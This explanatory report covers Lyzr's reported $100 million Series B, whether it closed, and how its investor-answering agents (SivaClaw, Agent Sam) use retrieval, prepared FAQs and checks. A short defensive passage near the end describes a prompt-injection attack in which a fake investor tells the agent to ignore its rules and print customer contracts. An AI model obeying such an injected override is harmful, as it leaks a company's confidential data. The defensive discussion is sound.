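# Lyzr's $100 million Series B and the AI agent that answered its investors

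## What is Lyzr, and what does raising a Series B involve?

In July 2026 Lyzr, a New York startup that sells software for building AI agents, announced that one of its agents, SivaClaw, had dealt with more than 130 investors for its $100 million Series B. This funding round would value the company at about $500 million. According to the announcement, which Pulse 2.0's *Lyzr AI Raises $100 Million Series B* reproduced, the agent also drafted investment memos, and the round drew about $400 million of investor interest.

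An AI agent is a language model connected to data and software tools so that it can carry out tasks as well as produce text. Private companies sell new shares to professional investors in successive rounds. The Series B follows the Series A and typically funds the expansion of a business that already has customers. Press accounts differ on whether Lyzr's round had closed.

### From data analyst to agent platform

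Siva Surendira wrote Lyzr's first code in April 2023. He had sold his cloud consultancy, PowerUp Cloud, to the Indian IT services firm LTI in 2019, for $20 million according to Lyzr (2024), and had then run LTI's cloud business for three years. In an interview for GetLatka's *How Lyzr AI Reached $12M Revenue and a $250M Valuation* (2026), he said the idea came from management reviews at LTI, where he would arrive with spreadsheets and pivot tables and executives would ask questions he had not prepared for. When OpenAI opened its GPT-3.5 model to programmers, he started building an AI data analyst that would read the spreadsheets and prepare its user for such questions. Its working name was DataGPT, according to Yadav's *Meet The 3 Founders from Harvard, Penn & Columbia*.

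That plan lasted about three months. Surendira found the open-source packages his analyst ran on hard to deploy and manage, even as a lone developer. He thought a large company would find it harder still, so he decided to sell the underlying layer instead. The first customer signed in December 2023.

Yadav lists three founders, though only Surendira was there at the start. Anirudh Narayan, Surendira's former colleague at the retailer Tesco, joined to run growth, and Jithin George, who had co-founded the advertising-software firm Voiro, joined to run engineering. Surendira says both arrived around January 2024. Entrepreneur India's *AI infrastructure firm Lyzr Secures USD 8 Mn Series A Funding* names Ankit Garg instead of George as the third founder. The company worked on a sales agent in 2024, which it has since discontinued, and launched its main product, Agent Studio, in January 2025.

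Agent Studio is a tool for building agents with little or no programming. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent startup Lyzr reportedly raising $100M at $500M valuation* (2026), the user types what the agent should do and picks a language model. A ready-made module for retrieval-augmented generation lets the agent search stored documents and base its answer on the passages it finds. Another component, Cognis, saves the key details of a conversation in a table that the agent can query later. A filter scans incoming requests for personal data and malicious code, and a separate check tests the accuracy of what the agent writes. For bigger jobs, the platform splits the task into steps and assigns each to a different agent. These features cover most of what an agent needs to answer investors, which is company documents, a way to search them, a record of who asked what, and some check on the answers.

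Lyzr has since added Architect, a similar product for business users that turns a written request into a plan, a set of agents and a working app. The company also sells labour, sending its own engineers to customers to get agents into daily use. It had about 130 staff in March 2026, with most of the engineering team in Bangalore. In July Surendira said it had 32 large corporate customers and 80,000 people building on the platform, which offers free accounts.

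Lyzr's main selling point is that customers can install its software in their own cloud account or on machines they own, and so keep their data and agents in-house. The language model may still run elsewhere, however. A bank that runs Lyzr on its own servers but picks a model hosted by OpenAI or Anthropic still sends text to that company. Surendira expects a large enterprise to do about 20% of its agent work on local hardware and 50% through the big cloud providers, and to send the remaining 20 or 30% directly to the AI labs. For customers who can't send any data out, Lyzr launched a version in May that makes no outside calls and uses models inside the customer's own systems (Lyzr, 2026). In-Q-Tel, the non-profit that invests on behalf of the US national security community, put money into the company at the same time. In July, Lyzr launched Optimus, an appliance with the software preinstalled,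 at prices from $10,000 to $1 million.

Lyzr calls all this a "third way" between open-source frameworks and closed systems. The frameworks include LangGraph, a code library that programmers use to connect models and tools. The closed systems include Agentforce, the agent product of the business-software company Salesforce. *Lyzr Raises $8M Series A Led to Build Agentic Operating Systems*, a company release that Lyzr's investor BGV reposted, argues that a framework is flexible but leaves the customer to build the security, compliance and governance layers alone, which is a serious burden for a bank. It says a closed platform includes those layers but ties the customer to one vendor and copes badly with work that crosses several companies' systems.

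This is a reasonable description of the two extremes, though a convenient one for Lyzr. The middle is more crowded than the phrase suggests. Surendira himself named Palantir and Databricks' Agent Bricks as rivals in recent deals, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon as sellers of competing platforms. He says Lyzr offers 50% more building blocks than these competitors and works faster, citing a prototype it delivered in ten days.

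### Accenture as investor, customer and sales partner

The consulting firm Accenture announced in October 2025 that it was investing in Lyzr through its venture arm, Accenture Ventures, on undisclosed terms. In March 2026 it led Lyzr's next round, a Series A+ at a $250 million valuation, according to Bloomberg's *Agentic AI Startup Lyzr Raises Funds at $250 Million Valuation* (2026). Surendira told GetLatka in July that Accenture was investing a third time.

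Accenture is also a Lyzr customer, according to both Entrepreneur India and Yadav, and it helps sell the product. In the October announcement, the two companies committed to bringing agents to banks and insurers together, and Lyzr got a place in Project Spotlight, a programme that gives startups access to Accenture's corporate clients. Surendira says the two firms visit customers together. All Lyzr's partners combined had brought in only 10% of its recurring revenue by then, but half of the deals it was still working on.

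Lyzr said in March that it had built a system with Accenture for corporate venture capital teams, the units through which large companies invest in startups. The system looks for young companies and evaluates them as possible investments. So by the time of its Series B, Lyzr had built agents for investors as well as for its own fundraising.

Accenture has used Lyzr's product and watched clients use it, so it knows far more than a fund that has only read a slide deck. But it gains from Lyzr's success through both its shares and the consulting work that comes with each installation, and whatever it buys from Lyzr adds to the revenue that others use to value those shares. Such arrangements are common in corporate venture capital and are not improper, but they make Accenture's money weaker evidence for a later investor than the same sum from a fund with no other business with Lyzr. That investor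 would want to know how much of Lyzr's revenue comes from its own shareholders. Another such shareholder is Firstsource, an outsourcing company that bought shares in the Series A and is among the clients that Yadav lists.

### The steps of a venture round

The best account of how venture investors work is still *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms about how they find, check and close deals. It describes the process from the investor's side. For the company raising money, a round runs roughly as follows.

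Raising a round usually starts with contact through somebody both parties know. Over 30% of the deals in the survey came through professional networks and another 20% through other investors. Investors found almost 30% themselves, and the company's management made the first approach in only 10%. The company then sends its deck, a short slide presentation of the business. DocSend, whose software tracks how people read shared documents, studied decks from seed rounds, the small rounds that precede a Series A. In that older study, the average deck had 19 pages and the average visit lasted under four minutes.

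Investors then ask questions by email, by phone and in meetings. They want to know how fast revenue is growing, who the customers are, whether those customers renew, and what the company does that Microsoft cannot. Investors who stay interested get access to the data room, a restricted online folder with the company's accounts, contracts and list of shareholders. After reading these documents, they ask further, more pointed questions.

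Meanwhile, the person at the fund who likes the deal has to persuade colleagues. The investment memo, which sets out the case for investing and the risks, matters at this stage. Venture firms ordinarily write their own, but Lyzr's agent drafted memos for them. The partners discuss the company and, if they want to continue, begin formal due diligence, in which they call references, study the market and compare the company with its peers.

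The lead investor then negotiates a term sheet, which summarizes the price and other conditions on which it would buy shares. The other investors generally join on the same terms. The investors in the survey were least flexible about their right to take part in later rounds, being paid first if the company is sold or wound up, and protection against a later sale of shares at a lower price. They were more flexible about dividends and the amount invested. Lawyers then draft the contracts, in which the company vouches for the facts it has presented. Deals can still collapse at this stage. If the deal survives, the parties sign, the investors send the money, and the company issues the shares.

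Gompers and colleagues place formal due diligence before the term sheet, but note that a fund eager to secure a deal will sometimes send a term sheet first and do its due diligence afterwards.

Most of the repetition comes early, when many investors ask about revenue, margins and competitors in slightly different words and the right answer is the same each time. Some data-room questions, such as where to find a contract, only require looking something up. Others, such as why a large customer left, need someone who was there and can decide how much to disclose. From the partner meeting onwards, the work is nearly all judgment and negotiation. The fund assesses the people, whom 95% of the firms in the survey called an important factor, and the two sides negotiate control and price.

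Firms also reject most companies early. For each deal it closes, a firm considers about 100 companies. It meets the management of one in four, takes a third of those to a partners' meeting and about half of the remainder into due diligence, and offers 1.7 term sheets. If 130 investors treated Lyzr as they treat the average company, some 30 would meet its management, ten or so would discuss it at a partners' meeting, five would begin due diligence and about two would offer term sheets. A fast-growing company in a fashionable field should do better than that. Even so, a tool that answers first questions saves effort at the stage with the most investors, and the few who remain make the decisions.

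### How long a deal takes

Gompers and colleagues also measured the time and work that go into a deal. The averages vary considerably by type of investor.

| Average per deal | All firms | Early-stage | Late-stage | Information technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to close | 83 | 73 | 106 | 59 |
| Hours of due diligence | 118 | 81 | 184 | 76 |
| References called | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |

A Series B for a software company falls somewhere between the last two columns, so two to three and a half months is a fair expectation. The hours are those spent by one investing firm and don't include the time founders spend answering questions. Founders repeat that work for every fund that gets in touch, and an agent like SivaClaw would take it over.

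DocSend's seed-round figures are closer to the founder's view. The average company contacted 58 investors, held 40 meetings and took 12.5 weeks to close its round. That is about 88 days, close to the survey's 83, although these companies raised only $1.3 million on average.

Both sets of data are old. The venture capitalists in NBER's *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (2016) answered between November 2015 and March 2016, years before language models could review a data room, and most were graduates of leading business schools or of one fellowship programme. Newer figures tend to measure something else. *Planning to Raise VC Every 18 Months Is Planning to Fail* (Walker, 2025) used data from Carta, a company that keeps shareholder records for startups, and found a median of more than two years between a Series A and a Series B. That figure doesn't measure how long a single round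 takes, but it does show how unusual Lyzr's pace is, with a Series A in October 2025 and a Series B under discussion nine months later.

### Pre-money and post-money valuation

A valuation is a price for the whole company. The pre-money valuation is the price before the new cash arrives, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the cash. The investors' share of the company is the sum they put in divided by the post-money valuation.

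Suppose, for illustration, that Lyzr had 10 million shares before the round. If $500 million is the post-money valuation, the company was worth $400 million before the investment, or $40 a share. The $100 million then buys 2.5 million new shares, which is 20% of the new total of 12.5 million. If $500 million is the pre-money valuation, each share costs $50 and the $100 million buys 2 million new shares, which is 16.7% of the new total of 12 million. The post-money valuation is then $600 million.

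Neither SiliconANGLE nor The Next Web's *Lyzr used its own AI agent to help raise a $100mn round* specifies whether the $500 million valuation is pre-money or post-money. If it is pre-money, each existing share is valued 25% higher than if it is post-money. Either way, the stake sold in the whole round would be smaller than the 23% that the average firm in the survey aims for in a single company, and several investors would probably have to share it.

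## Did the round close, and what has been confirmed?

Nobody outside Lyzr has publicly confirmed that the Series B closed. By early December 2026, no investor was known to have said it had signed or sent money, and Lyzr had not named a lead. The claim that the round closed is based on one ambiguous LinkedIn post by the company and a few articles that add no evidence.

### From "in talks" to "closed"

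On 8 July 2026 Surendira told GetLatka that Lyzr was "in talks" for a $100 million Series B. The interviewer, Nathan Latka, asked whether he would sell the whole company for $400 million in cash. Surendira answered that such a buyer couldn't afford it, and that Latka could probably guess the valuation the new round was heading for. When Latka said he couldn't, Surendira declined to give a number, saying it was too early and he would let the market decide.

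The interview doesn't show how far the talks had got, since a chief executive negotiating a price has good reason to be vague. The talks had probably been going on for a while. *Lyzr Used Its Own AI Agent to Raise $100 Million* (Ellison, 2026) puts the fundraising at eight weeks, which would mean it started around the middle of May. But when Latka asked on 8 July how much Lyzr had raised to date, Surendira said $14.5 million, all of it from earlier rounds.

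Bloomberg reported the raise the next day. SiliconANGLE, which summarized Bloomberg's story that afternoon, wrote that Lyzr was "reportedly raising" the money. The Next Web wrote that Lyzr described the round as on track rather than closed, and that the company had not said who was leading it or when it expected the round to close.

The first claim that the round was complete followed within hours. CFi.CN, a Chinese financial news site, published a short item titled *AI智能体自主完成1亿美元融资* (2026) at 07:14 Chinese time on 10 July. That was the evening of 9 July in New York, less than three hours after SiliconANGLE had last updated its article. The item said, citing unspecified reports, that Lyzr had recently completed the round. Its headline, in English "AI agent autonomously completes $100 million financing", credited the agent with completing it, although Lyzr has always maintained that people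 did the closing.

Other outlets were more careful. Caproasia's *United States Enterprise AI Agent Startup Lyzr to Raise $100 Million* (2026), also from 10 July, said only that Lyzr "is raising" the money. Inc. Russia, in an undated article, wrote that the round had not officially closed and that the main figures came from the company. It considered it too early to treat the episode as proof that the technology was mature.

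On 11 July, Pulse 2.0 wrote that Lyzr "has closed" the round. Four days later, Fry (2026) wrote on the investment site InvestorPlace, in *AI Is No Longer Just Building Companies*, that Lyzr had "recently raised $100 million".

Within a week, coverage had gone from describing a round in progress to describing a finished one. Neither CFi.CN nor Pulse 2.0 gave a closing date, a lead or the name of a single new investor, any of which would have suggested fresh reporting. Part of the confusion comes from the verb "raise". A company is "raising" money from its first email to an investor, so a headline about an agent that helps "raise a $100mn round", as The Next Web's did, can describe either an attempt or a success. Ellison's headline has the same ambiguity, but the article states that the round was on track and that final terms could still change.

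Ellison's article, which was online by 30 July, is weak evidence that the round was still open at the end of the month. The byline describes Ellison as a "Forkast mind", apparently the site's term for an AI author, and the wording about the round closely follows the coverage of 9 July.

### What Lyzr's LinkedIn post claims

The best evidence that the round closed is the post that Pulse 2.0 reproduced. In it, Lyzr refers to "Our $100M Series B" and says it received interest worth four times what it had set out to raise. The post also says that people, not the agent SivaClaw, closed the round.

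Taken literally, this means that people had closed the round, so Pulse 2.0's reading is fair. But the sentence is about who does the closing, and the word "either" links it to the Series A, which certainly had closed. Someone writing loosely about the division of labour between people and software could have written it before the contracts were signed. Lyzr doesn't announce the closing as news anywhere in the post. It gives no date, investors or valuation, and it states a target but not how much money had arrived.

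The Next Web's 9 July report and Pulse 2.0's 11 July report could both be right if the parties signed in between. Two days is very little time to get from "on track" to a closing, but the last signatures on a nearly finished deal can come quickly. Venture rounds also sometimes close in stages, with the lead's money arriving first and other investors signing weeks or months later. Lyzr could then have truthfully described the round as both closed and still in progress. Nothing it has published shows that this happened.

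Lyzr's March 2026 release on its previous round, the Series A+, gave the amount, the valuation, the lead investor (Accenture) and another investor (Rocketship VC). Of these four details, the July post gives only the amount. Bloomberg cited the March release when it reported on 9 March that the Series A+ had closed.

Lyzr said in its March release that it had raised $14.5 million in the Series A+, but in July Surendira told GetLatka that this was the total for two rounds, $8 million from the Series A and $6.5 million from the Series A+. The two statements contradict each other. A named lead investor makes it much more likely that a round took place, but the advertised amount may still need checking.

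In the summer of 2025, Lyzr put out a release about Agent Sam, the agent it had built for its Series A, while that round was still open. *Lyzr Flips the Script on Funding*, the copy in Journal of Cyber Policy, describes the round as "underway", with some early interest already committed, and invites investors to contact Sam directly to begin their checks. Lyzr did not announce the finished round until October. The July 2026 post may also have used an unfinished fundraise to advertise the company's agents.

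### Agent Sam and SivaClaw

The agent Lyzr built for its Series B is called SivaClaw, the name the company uses in its own post. The Next Web called it Agent Sam, but Lyzr's post uses that name only for the agent that worked on the Series A. CFi.CN, Inc. Russia, Pulse 2.0 and Ellison also call the 2026 agent SivaClaw, while SiliconANGLE doesn't name it.

The mix-up is easy to understand, because Lyzr had publicized the name Agent Sam for a year. The Next Web quotes Lyzr's co-founder Narayan as saying that Agent Sam cut a typical one-month fundraising cycle to two weeks, but he was talking about the $8 million Series A. A reader who thinks one agent handled both rounds could easily credit the $100 million round with the same result.

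It is less clear how much the two agents have in common. Pulse 2.0 calls SivaClaw a more capable iteration of Agent Sam, and Ellison likewise treats Agent Sam as an earlier version, but Lyzr wrote in its post only that it "built" SivaClaw this year. According to Inc. Russia, Surendira said Lyzr planned to release SivaClaw's source code. If it does, outsiders could see how SivaClaw works, but they would also need Agent Sam's code to compare the two.

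### Who stands behind the figures

The accounts also disagree about the source of the $400 million figure. SiliconANGLE wrote that Bloomberg had cited sources for it. The Next Web attributed it to Lyzr. Inc. Russia wrote that Bloomberg had reported it as Lyzr's own estimate.

Bloomberg's sources may have included investors, who could have described demand from the buyers' side, or they may have been people at Lyzr. Their identity matters less because Lyzr published the $400 million figure under its own name on LinkedIn. No investor is known to have confirmed it. Pulse 2.0 described the round as four times oversubscribed, which normally means that investors have asked to buy more shares than are on offer. Lyzr claimed only interest, which does not commit anyone to invest.

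The $500 million valuation is less well confirmed, and it remains Lyzr's target until a lead investor signs at that price. Lyzr left it out of the LinkedIn post, and Surendira had refused to name a valuation on 8 July. SiliconANGLE, citing Bloomberg, reported it as an expected figure. The Next Web and Inc. Russia described it as the company's own figure, and The Next Web added that no named lead had confirmed it.

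Surendira's remark to GetLatka about a third investment makes Accenture the closest to a named investor in the Series B. He said in the same interview that several other systems integrators, firms that install and connect software for large companies, were investing in Lyzr. He didn't say how much any of them would invest or whether Accenture would lead. Accenture is not known to have commented.

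### August to December 2026

On 4 August, Lyzr (2026) announced a partnership with Awestruck, a Pennsylvania advertising agency with a new AI consulting division. Awestruck would study how its clients work and find uses for AI, and Lyzr would supply the platform for building the agents. The release ends with a description of Lyzr, its offices and the industries it serves, but doesn't mention a Series B. An undated Lyzr release about software for governments and regulated industries uses the same description and doesn't mention the round either.

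Two releases on other subjects prove little, because a company need not mention its funding when it announces a partnership. Many startups do, however, mention a large recent round in their standard company description. It is more significant that by early December no closing announcement from Lyzr had surfaced and no investor had come forward as the lead.

Some delay between a closing and its announcement is normal. Surendira dates the Series A+ to February 2026, and Lyzr announced it on 9 March. Five months would be a much longer wait, especially for a company that had already publicized the amount and the agent's part in raising it. Companies sometimes delay such news to combine it with a product launch or because an investor prefers privacy. But announcing a finished $100 million round would help Lyzr win over the cautious banks and government agencies it sells to, and would follow up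 on the publicity it began in July. The lack of an announcement is therefore some evidence against a closing on the reported terms. The round may still have been open in December, or it may have closed quietly, perhaps for a smaller amount or at a different price.

### What a Form D could settle

A public filing could offer better evidence than any of the articles. Most US venture rounds use Regulation D, which lets companies sell shares privately without registering them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company that relies on those rules must file a short notice with the SEC, called a Form D, within 15 days of the date the first investor becomes irrevocably bound to invest. If Lyzr closed its round under these rules by 11 July, its Form D was due before the end of that month.

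The form gives the total size of the offering, the amount sold so far, the date of the first sale and the number of investors who have bought. It also lists the company's directors and executives. It doesn't state the valuation, and it names an investor only if that investor also holds a position the company must list, such as a board seat. Anyone can read these notices for free in EDGAR, the SEC's online database.

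A Form D for the Series B would show whether Lyzr had sold the full $100 million or only part of it. One for the Series A+ could help settle whether that round raised $14.5 million or $6.5 million. The company fills in the form itself, but a false statement to a federal regulator has much more serious consequences than an imprecise LinkedIn post. None of the articles on the Series B cites such a filing.

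The absence of a Form D would not prove that the round failed to close. A company doesn't automatically lose its exemption by failing to file, and some startups file late or not at all, partly because reporters and competitors watch EDGAR for funding news. A company can also rely directly on an exemption in the Securities Act that requires no Form D. Sales to investors outside the United States can fall under separate rules that don't require one either, which is relevant here because Middle Eastern venture firms were reportedly among those interested in Lyzr.

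### The main claims and their status

| Claim | Source | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lyzr sought $100 million | Surendira in GetLatka; Lyzr's post in Pulse 2.0 | Confirmed by the company |
| The round closed | CFi.CN and Pulse 2.0; implied by Lyzr's post | Unconfirmed; no known closing date or lead |
| The valuation is about $500 million | Bloomberg, according to SiliconANGLE; Lyzr, according to The Next Web | Not confirmed by any named investor |
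| Investors showed $400 million of interest | Lyzr's post in Pulse 2.0 | Company claim; not a commitment to invest |
| Accenture is investing a third time | Surendira in GetLatka | No known confirmation from Accenture |
| The Series B agent was SivaClaw | Lyzr's post in Pulse 2.0 | Confirmed by the company; Agent Sam worked on the Series A |

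## How does an agent that answers investors work, and how often do such systems err?

Agent Sam, the agent from Lyzr's Series A, is the best guide to how such an agent works, because Lyzr has explained in some detail how it built Agent Sam but little is public about how SivaClaw works. Lyzr's *How We Built Agent Sam to Raise $15M Series A Funding* (July 2025) is an engineer's account of the project. Lyzr's *The Fundraising Agent Playbook* (November 2025) explains how founders can build a similar agent on Lyzr's platform. Both advertise the platform, but they are specific enough to show what the agent did with a question and where it could go wrong.

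Agent Sam was built around Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. A general-purpose model has no information about a startup's revenue or contracts, so most of the work went into giving it the right facts at the right moment. Lyzr divides this material into three layers: standing instructions, a searchable store of documents, and live queries to business systems.

### Instructions, documents and live data

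The standing instructions are text that the model receives with every question. They gave Agent Sam its name and its job, answering the questions investors ask before due diligence. They also set its tone and listed the subjects it had to leave to the founders, such as the share price. The engineer rewrote them repeatedly as tests showed what the agent lacked.

The document store holds the material an investor would otherwise request by email. Lyzr's checklist includes the pitch deck, a three-year financial model, customer case studies, the product roadmap, a competitor analysis, staff biographies and a list of shareholders with the names removed. Agent Sam kept its documents in Qdrant, a database that finds text by similarity of meaning. The engineer chose Qdrant mainly because Lyzr's platform suggested it by default.

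The agent uses live queries for figures that change too often to keep in a document. It requests current revenue from the payment processor Stripe, deals in progress from the sales software HubSpot, or share ownership from Carta. If an investor asks about revenue in July, a live query should return July's figure rather than the one in a pitch deck written in May.

It isn't certain how much of this third layer existed when investors first used Agent Sam. The engineer mentions only uploaded documents, and the live connections appear in the playbook four months later. But Lyzr had already promised in its release of 10 July 2025, in Journal of Cyber Policy, that Sam would share "real-time operational insights", and it wrote in the playbook that live data from Stripe and Carta had helped it fix problems with accuracy.

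A live figure can also be wrong. Stripe holds subscriptions and payments, but somebody has to decide which count as recurring revenue, how to treat discounts and free trials, and how to spread an annual contract over twelve months. Large companies often pay invoices by bank transfer, so a firm that sells to banks may have customers who never appear in Stripe. If Lyzr's deck counted those customers and its live query didn't, the agent would have two answers to the same question and need a rule for choosing between them.

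### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Retrieval-augmented generation is the method behind the document store. According to Inc. Russia, Surendira said the 2026 agent could answer repetitive questions after training on data about the company, its finances, team and product. *Agent Sam*, the agent's listing on the product-launch site Product Hunt, also describes it as "trained on your startup". Strictly speaking, training means adjusting the numbers inside a model. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and gives it the relevant text with each question.

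Software prepares each document once. It first extracts the text and cuts it into chunks, often of a few hundred words. A second, smaller model, called the embedding model, then turns each chunk into a vector, which is a long list of numbers that represents what the chunk is about. Chunks on similar subjects get similar vectors. Qdrant stores each vector next to the chunk it came from.

When an investor types a question, the embedding model turns that into a vector as well, and Qdrant finds the chunks whose vectors are closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

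cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the vector of the question and b is the vector of a chunk. The result approaches 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction and is around 0 when the texts have little in common. The software picks the few chunks with the highest scores and pastes them into a prompt with the standing instructions and the question. The model then writes its answer from that prompt and can name the documents the chunks came from, as Agent Sam did.

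Unlike a word search, a search by meaning can give an investor who asks "who pays you?" the customer case studies even if none of them contains the word "pays". But the method has typical failures. "Revenue in the first quarter" and "revenue in the second quarter" are almost the same phrase, so their vectors are close together and the search may return the wrong one. A chunk may contain a row of figures without the heading that gives the year or currency. If the store contains both the March and June decks, the similarity score doesn't favour the newer one. In each case the model may still write a fluent, confident answer.

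### Prepared answers

Lyzr reduced these risks by writing many of the answers in advance. The engineer and the chief financial officer spent weeks going through past conversations with investors and sorted the questions by theme, such as finances, competition, team and sales. According to the playbook, a founder who has never raised money can start with 20 to 30 likely questions and add others as investors ask them.

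Each entry in this FAQ contains an answer, context, data as proof, and a limit on what the agent may disclose. The playbook's example concerns monthly recurring revenue (MRR), which is one-twelfth of ARR. The answer is that MRR is $125,000 as of the second quarter of 2025 and is growing 35% month over month. The context attributes 60% of the growth to expansion among large customers and 40% to mid-sized companies that adopted the product themselves. The proof is that MRR rose from $75,000 in the first quarter to $125,000 in the second, with $180,000 projected for the third. If an investor asks about individual customers, the agent should reply that contract details are confidential and that the chief executive can discuss them with qualified investors.

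With an entry like this, the model only has to recognize the question and reword a reply that a person has written, which is much easier than working out an answer from a spreadsheet. The context is useful because an investor who hears a revenue figure usually asks next what is driving it.

### One question through every layer

The playbook also follows a sample question through the system: "How's your revenue trending and who are your customers?" The agent first checks its standing instructions, which allow it to share revenue figures. It then queries Stripe, which returns monthly recurring revenue (MRR) of $125,000 for the current month and $92,000 for the month before. Next it searches Qdrant, which returns customer logos and case studies. The model combines these results into an answer that gives the MRR, puts monthly growth at 35%, lists Accenture, AWS and AirAsia as key customers, and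 offers a case study.

A language model can't open Stripe by itself, so in a typical agent it writes a short structured request. Ordinary software sends the request to Stripe and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. Lyzr's platform manages these requests and results, so the founder only has to decide which information belongs in which layer.

The sample answer gives the increase from $92,000 to $125,000 as 35%. The exact figure is 35.9%, a difference too small to matter to an investor. But the example shows that even a simple question about revenue can require the agent to find two numbers, make sure they measure the same thing, and calculate the percentage change correctly.

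Suppose the investor then asks, "And how much does the biggest one pay?" Agent Sam's short-term memory supplies the earlier exchange, so the model can interpret "one" as a customer. The disclosure limit in the FAQ now applies, so the agent should decline to answer and offer a conversation with the chief executive. Lyzr also gave the agent a long-term memory, which kept the main themes of conversations too long for the model to process at once. Any such summary drops details, which can matter if one of them was the condition attached to a number.

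### Why Lyzr chose Claude in 2025

Lyzr tried three models. It found OpenAI's GPT-4o good in general, but GPT-4o occasionally invented financial data and often confused one metric with another. Google's Gemini 2.5 was fast and cheap, but its tone remained too casual even after several rounds of instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned better about financial figures, kept track of questions with several parts, and was more cautious when uncertain. Lyzr considered this caution crucial for conversations about an investment.

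This ranking comes from one team, which tried the models of mid-2025 on its own questions. GPT-4o was a year old by then, and Lyzr didn't list OpenAI's newer models, built for step-by-step reasoning, among those it had tried. Developers have since replaced all three models with stronger ones, so the ranking can't help a founder choose a model now. The failure that Lyzr noticed in GPT-4o is still worth testing for, because an agent that confuses MRR with ARR is wrong by a factor of twelve.

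### Checks and handover to a founder

The platform runs several checks on the model's inputs and outputs, and the playbook urges founders to switch on all of them. Redaction removes personal data. A groundedness check compares the answer with the documents the model received. Lyzr's documentation also describes a step called reflection, in which, before the user sees anything, the model reviews its draft against facts and rules the company has entered.

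Lyzr also lists protection against prompt injection, an attack in which someone writes a message that overrides the agent's instructions. A competitor posing as an investor might tell the agent to ignore its rules and print the customer contracts. Redaction would help little, since it looks for personal data and a contract price isn't personal. The disclosure limits in the FAQ are only instructions too, so a clever message may get around them. The surest protection is to give the agent no access to secret documents. Lyzr's advice to load a shareholder list without names follows this principle, as did its practice of opening the data room in tiers, depending on an investor's application.

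The agent should pass some questions to a person. The playbook's examples include what Lyzr would do if its main market collapsed or if Google copied the product tomorrow. Questions about valuation, board seats and other deal terms should also go to the founders. These are fairly easy to recognize. A question about why a certain customer left is harder to recognize because it looks like a request for a fact. The agent may find a sentence in a sales report that seems to answer it, and use that instead of passing the question on.

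Lyzr's claims for these checks vary in strength. The engineer promises "no hallucination of financial metrics", and the playbook says the agent never makes up data. But on a product page about the same controls, Lyzr says only that agents become "more likely" to stay within their limits or admit what they don't know. The weaker claim is the believable one, because the check is usually itself a model that makes mistakes. A Stanford lecture on grounded answers covers two common techniques. One uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The other has the system answer the same question several times and compares the answers, on the theory that an invented fact tends to change between attempts.

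In its March 2026 release, Lyzr described a design in which several agents evaluate a prompt at the same time and determine the best response. This should catch many random errors, but it helps much less when all the agents read the same faulty document.

### A wrong answer that passes the check

The sample FAQ entry on revenue happens to show the problem. If MRR grew 35% a month from $75,000, it would reach about $185,000 after three months (75,000 × 1.35³), but the entry gives $125,000.

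| | MRR in the sample entry | Monthly growth this implies | MRR at 35% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2025 | $75,000 | – | $75,000 |
| Second quarter 2025 | $125,000 | 18.6% | $185,000 |
| Third quarter 2025 (projected) | $180,000 | 12.9% | $454,000 |

These numbers may be purely illustrative, but they may well be close to the real ones. $125,000 a month is $1.5 million a year, which is the ARR that Lyzr displayed on its investor page, according to the same playbook.

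They can be reconciled using the Stripe figures in the playbook's other example, which put the previous month's MRR at $92,000. If MRR rose from $75,000 to $92,000 over two months and then to $125,000 in the third, it grew about 35% in that last month. But "growing 35% month-over-month" suggests a steady pace, and an investor who extended it for a year would expect MRR to multiply by almost 37. At the 12.9% implied by Lyzr's projection, it would multiply by a little over four.

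A groundedness check can't detect this error. The Stanford lecture defines a grounded response as one in which every claim can be traced to a document in the collection. The test is whether a reader would agree that the claim is true "according to" the documents. According to the FAQ, MRR is growing 35% a month, so an agent that repeats this passes, and would pass even if the chief financial officer had typed the wrong number. Catching the error requires recalculating the growth rate from the figures beside it. A careful model might do that if asked, but prepared answers are meant to make such calculations unnecessary.

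Lyzr's own publications contain a more serious example. The engineer's account and the playbook both refer to a "$15M Series A", but Lyzr had announced in October 2025, a month before the playbook appeared, that the round raised $8 million. Agent Sam's page suggested several questions to investors, including "How much funding have you raised so far?" An agent with both the playbook and the October announcement in its store could give either number for the Series A and cite a company document to support it.

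A mistake in the prepared FAQ reaches every investor who asks about it, in the same words each time, while a founder who misstates a growth rate on the phone misleads only one. But the FAQ mistake is easier to find and correct, because the agent logs its conversations and the company can look up who received the wrong answer.

### How often models get financial questions wrong

Lyzr advertises "99% verification accuracy" on its *Hallucination Manager* product page and attributes the figure to Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and Lyzr's additional checks. Amazon uses almost the same phrase, "up to 99%", for a Bedrock feature that translates a company's written policies into formal logic and tests answers against them. If Lyzr's number comes from that feature, it measures how well a system detects violations of explicit rules, such as those on who qualifies for parental leave, rather than the share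 of investors' questions that an agent answers correctly.

The Next Web reported that Lyzr has also built a simulation engine that can run more than 10,000 tests on an agent before it goes into use. If an agent passed 10,000 tests, a standard statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of tests) would put its true error rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence. But this applies only to questions like those in the tests, and only if somebody has independently checked the expected answers. If software generates both the questions and the expected answers from the same FAQ, an agent that repeats the $125,000 entry will pass every time, whether or not the entry is correct.

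Researchers outside Lyzr have measured how accurately models answer questions about public companies' documents. In an early test, *FinanceBench* by Islam and colleagues (2023), researchers put 150 questions about company filings to several models and checked the answers by hand. GPT-4 Turbo, searching one store that held all the filings, answered 19% of the questions correctly and 13% falsely, and declined to answer the rest. It reached 50% with a separate store for each filing and 85% when the researchers gave it the right passages, so most of the failures came from search.

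Search has improved a great deal since. In 2025 the company Vectify AI reported 98.7% on the same 150 questions. Instead of using vector search, its system has the model read a table of contents for each filing and decide which section to open, as a human analyst would. The questions had been public for over a year by then, so developers could tune their systems to them, but tuning alone probably doesn't explain so large a gain.

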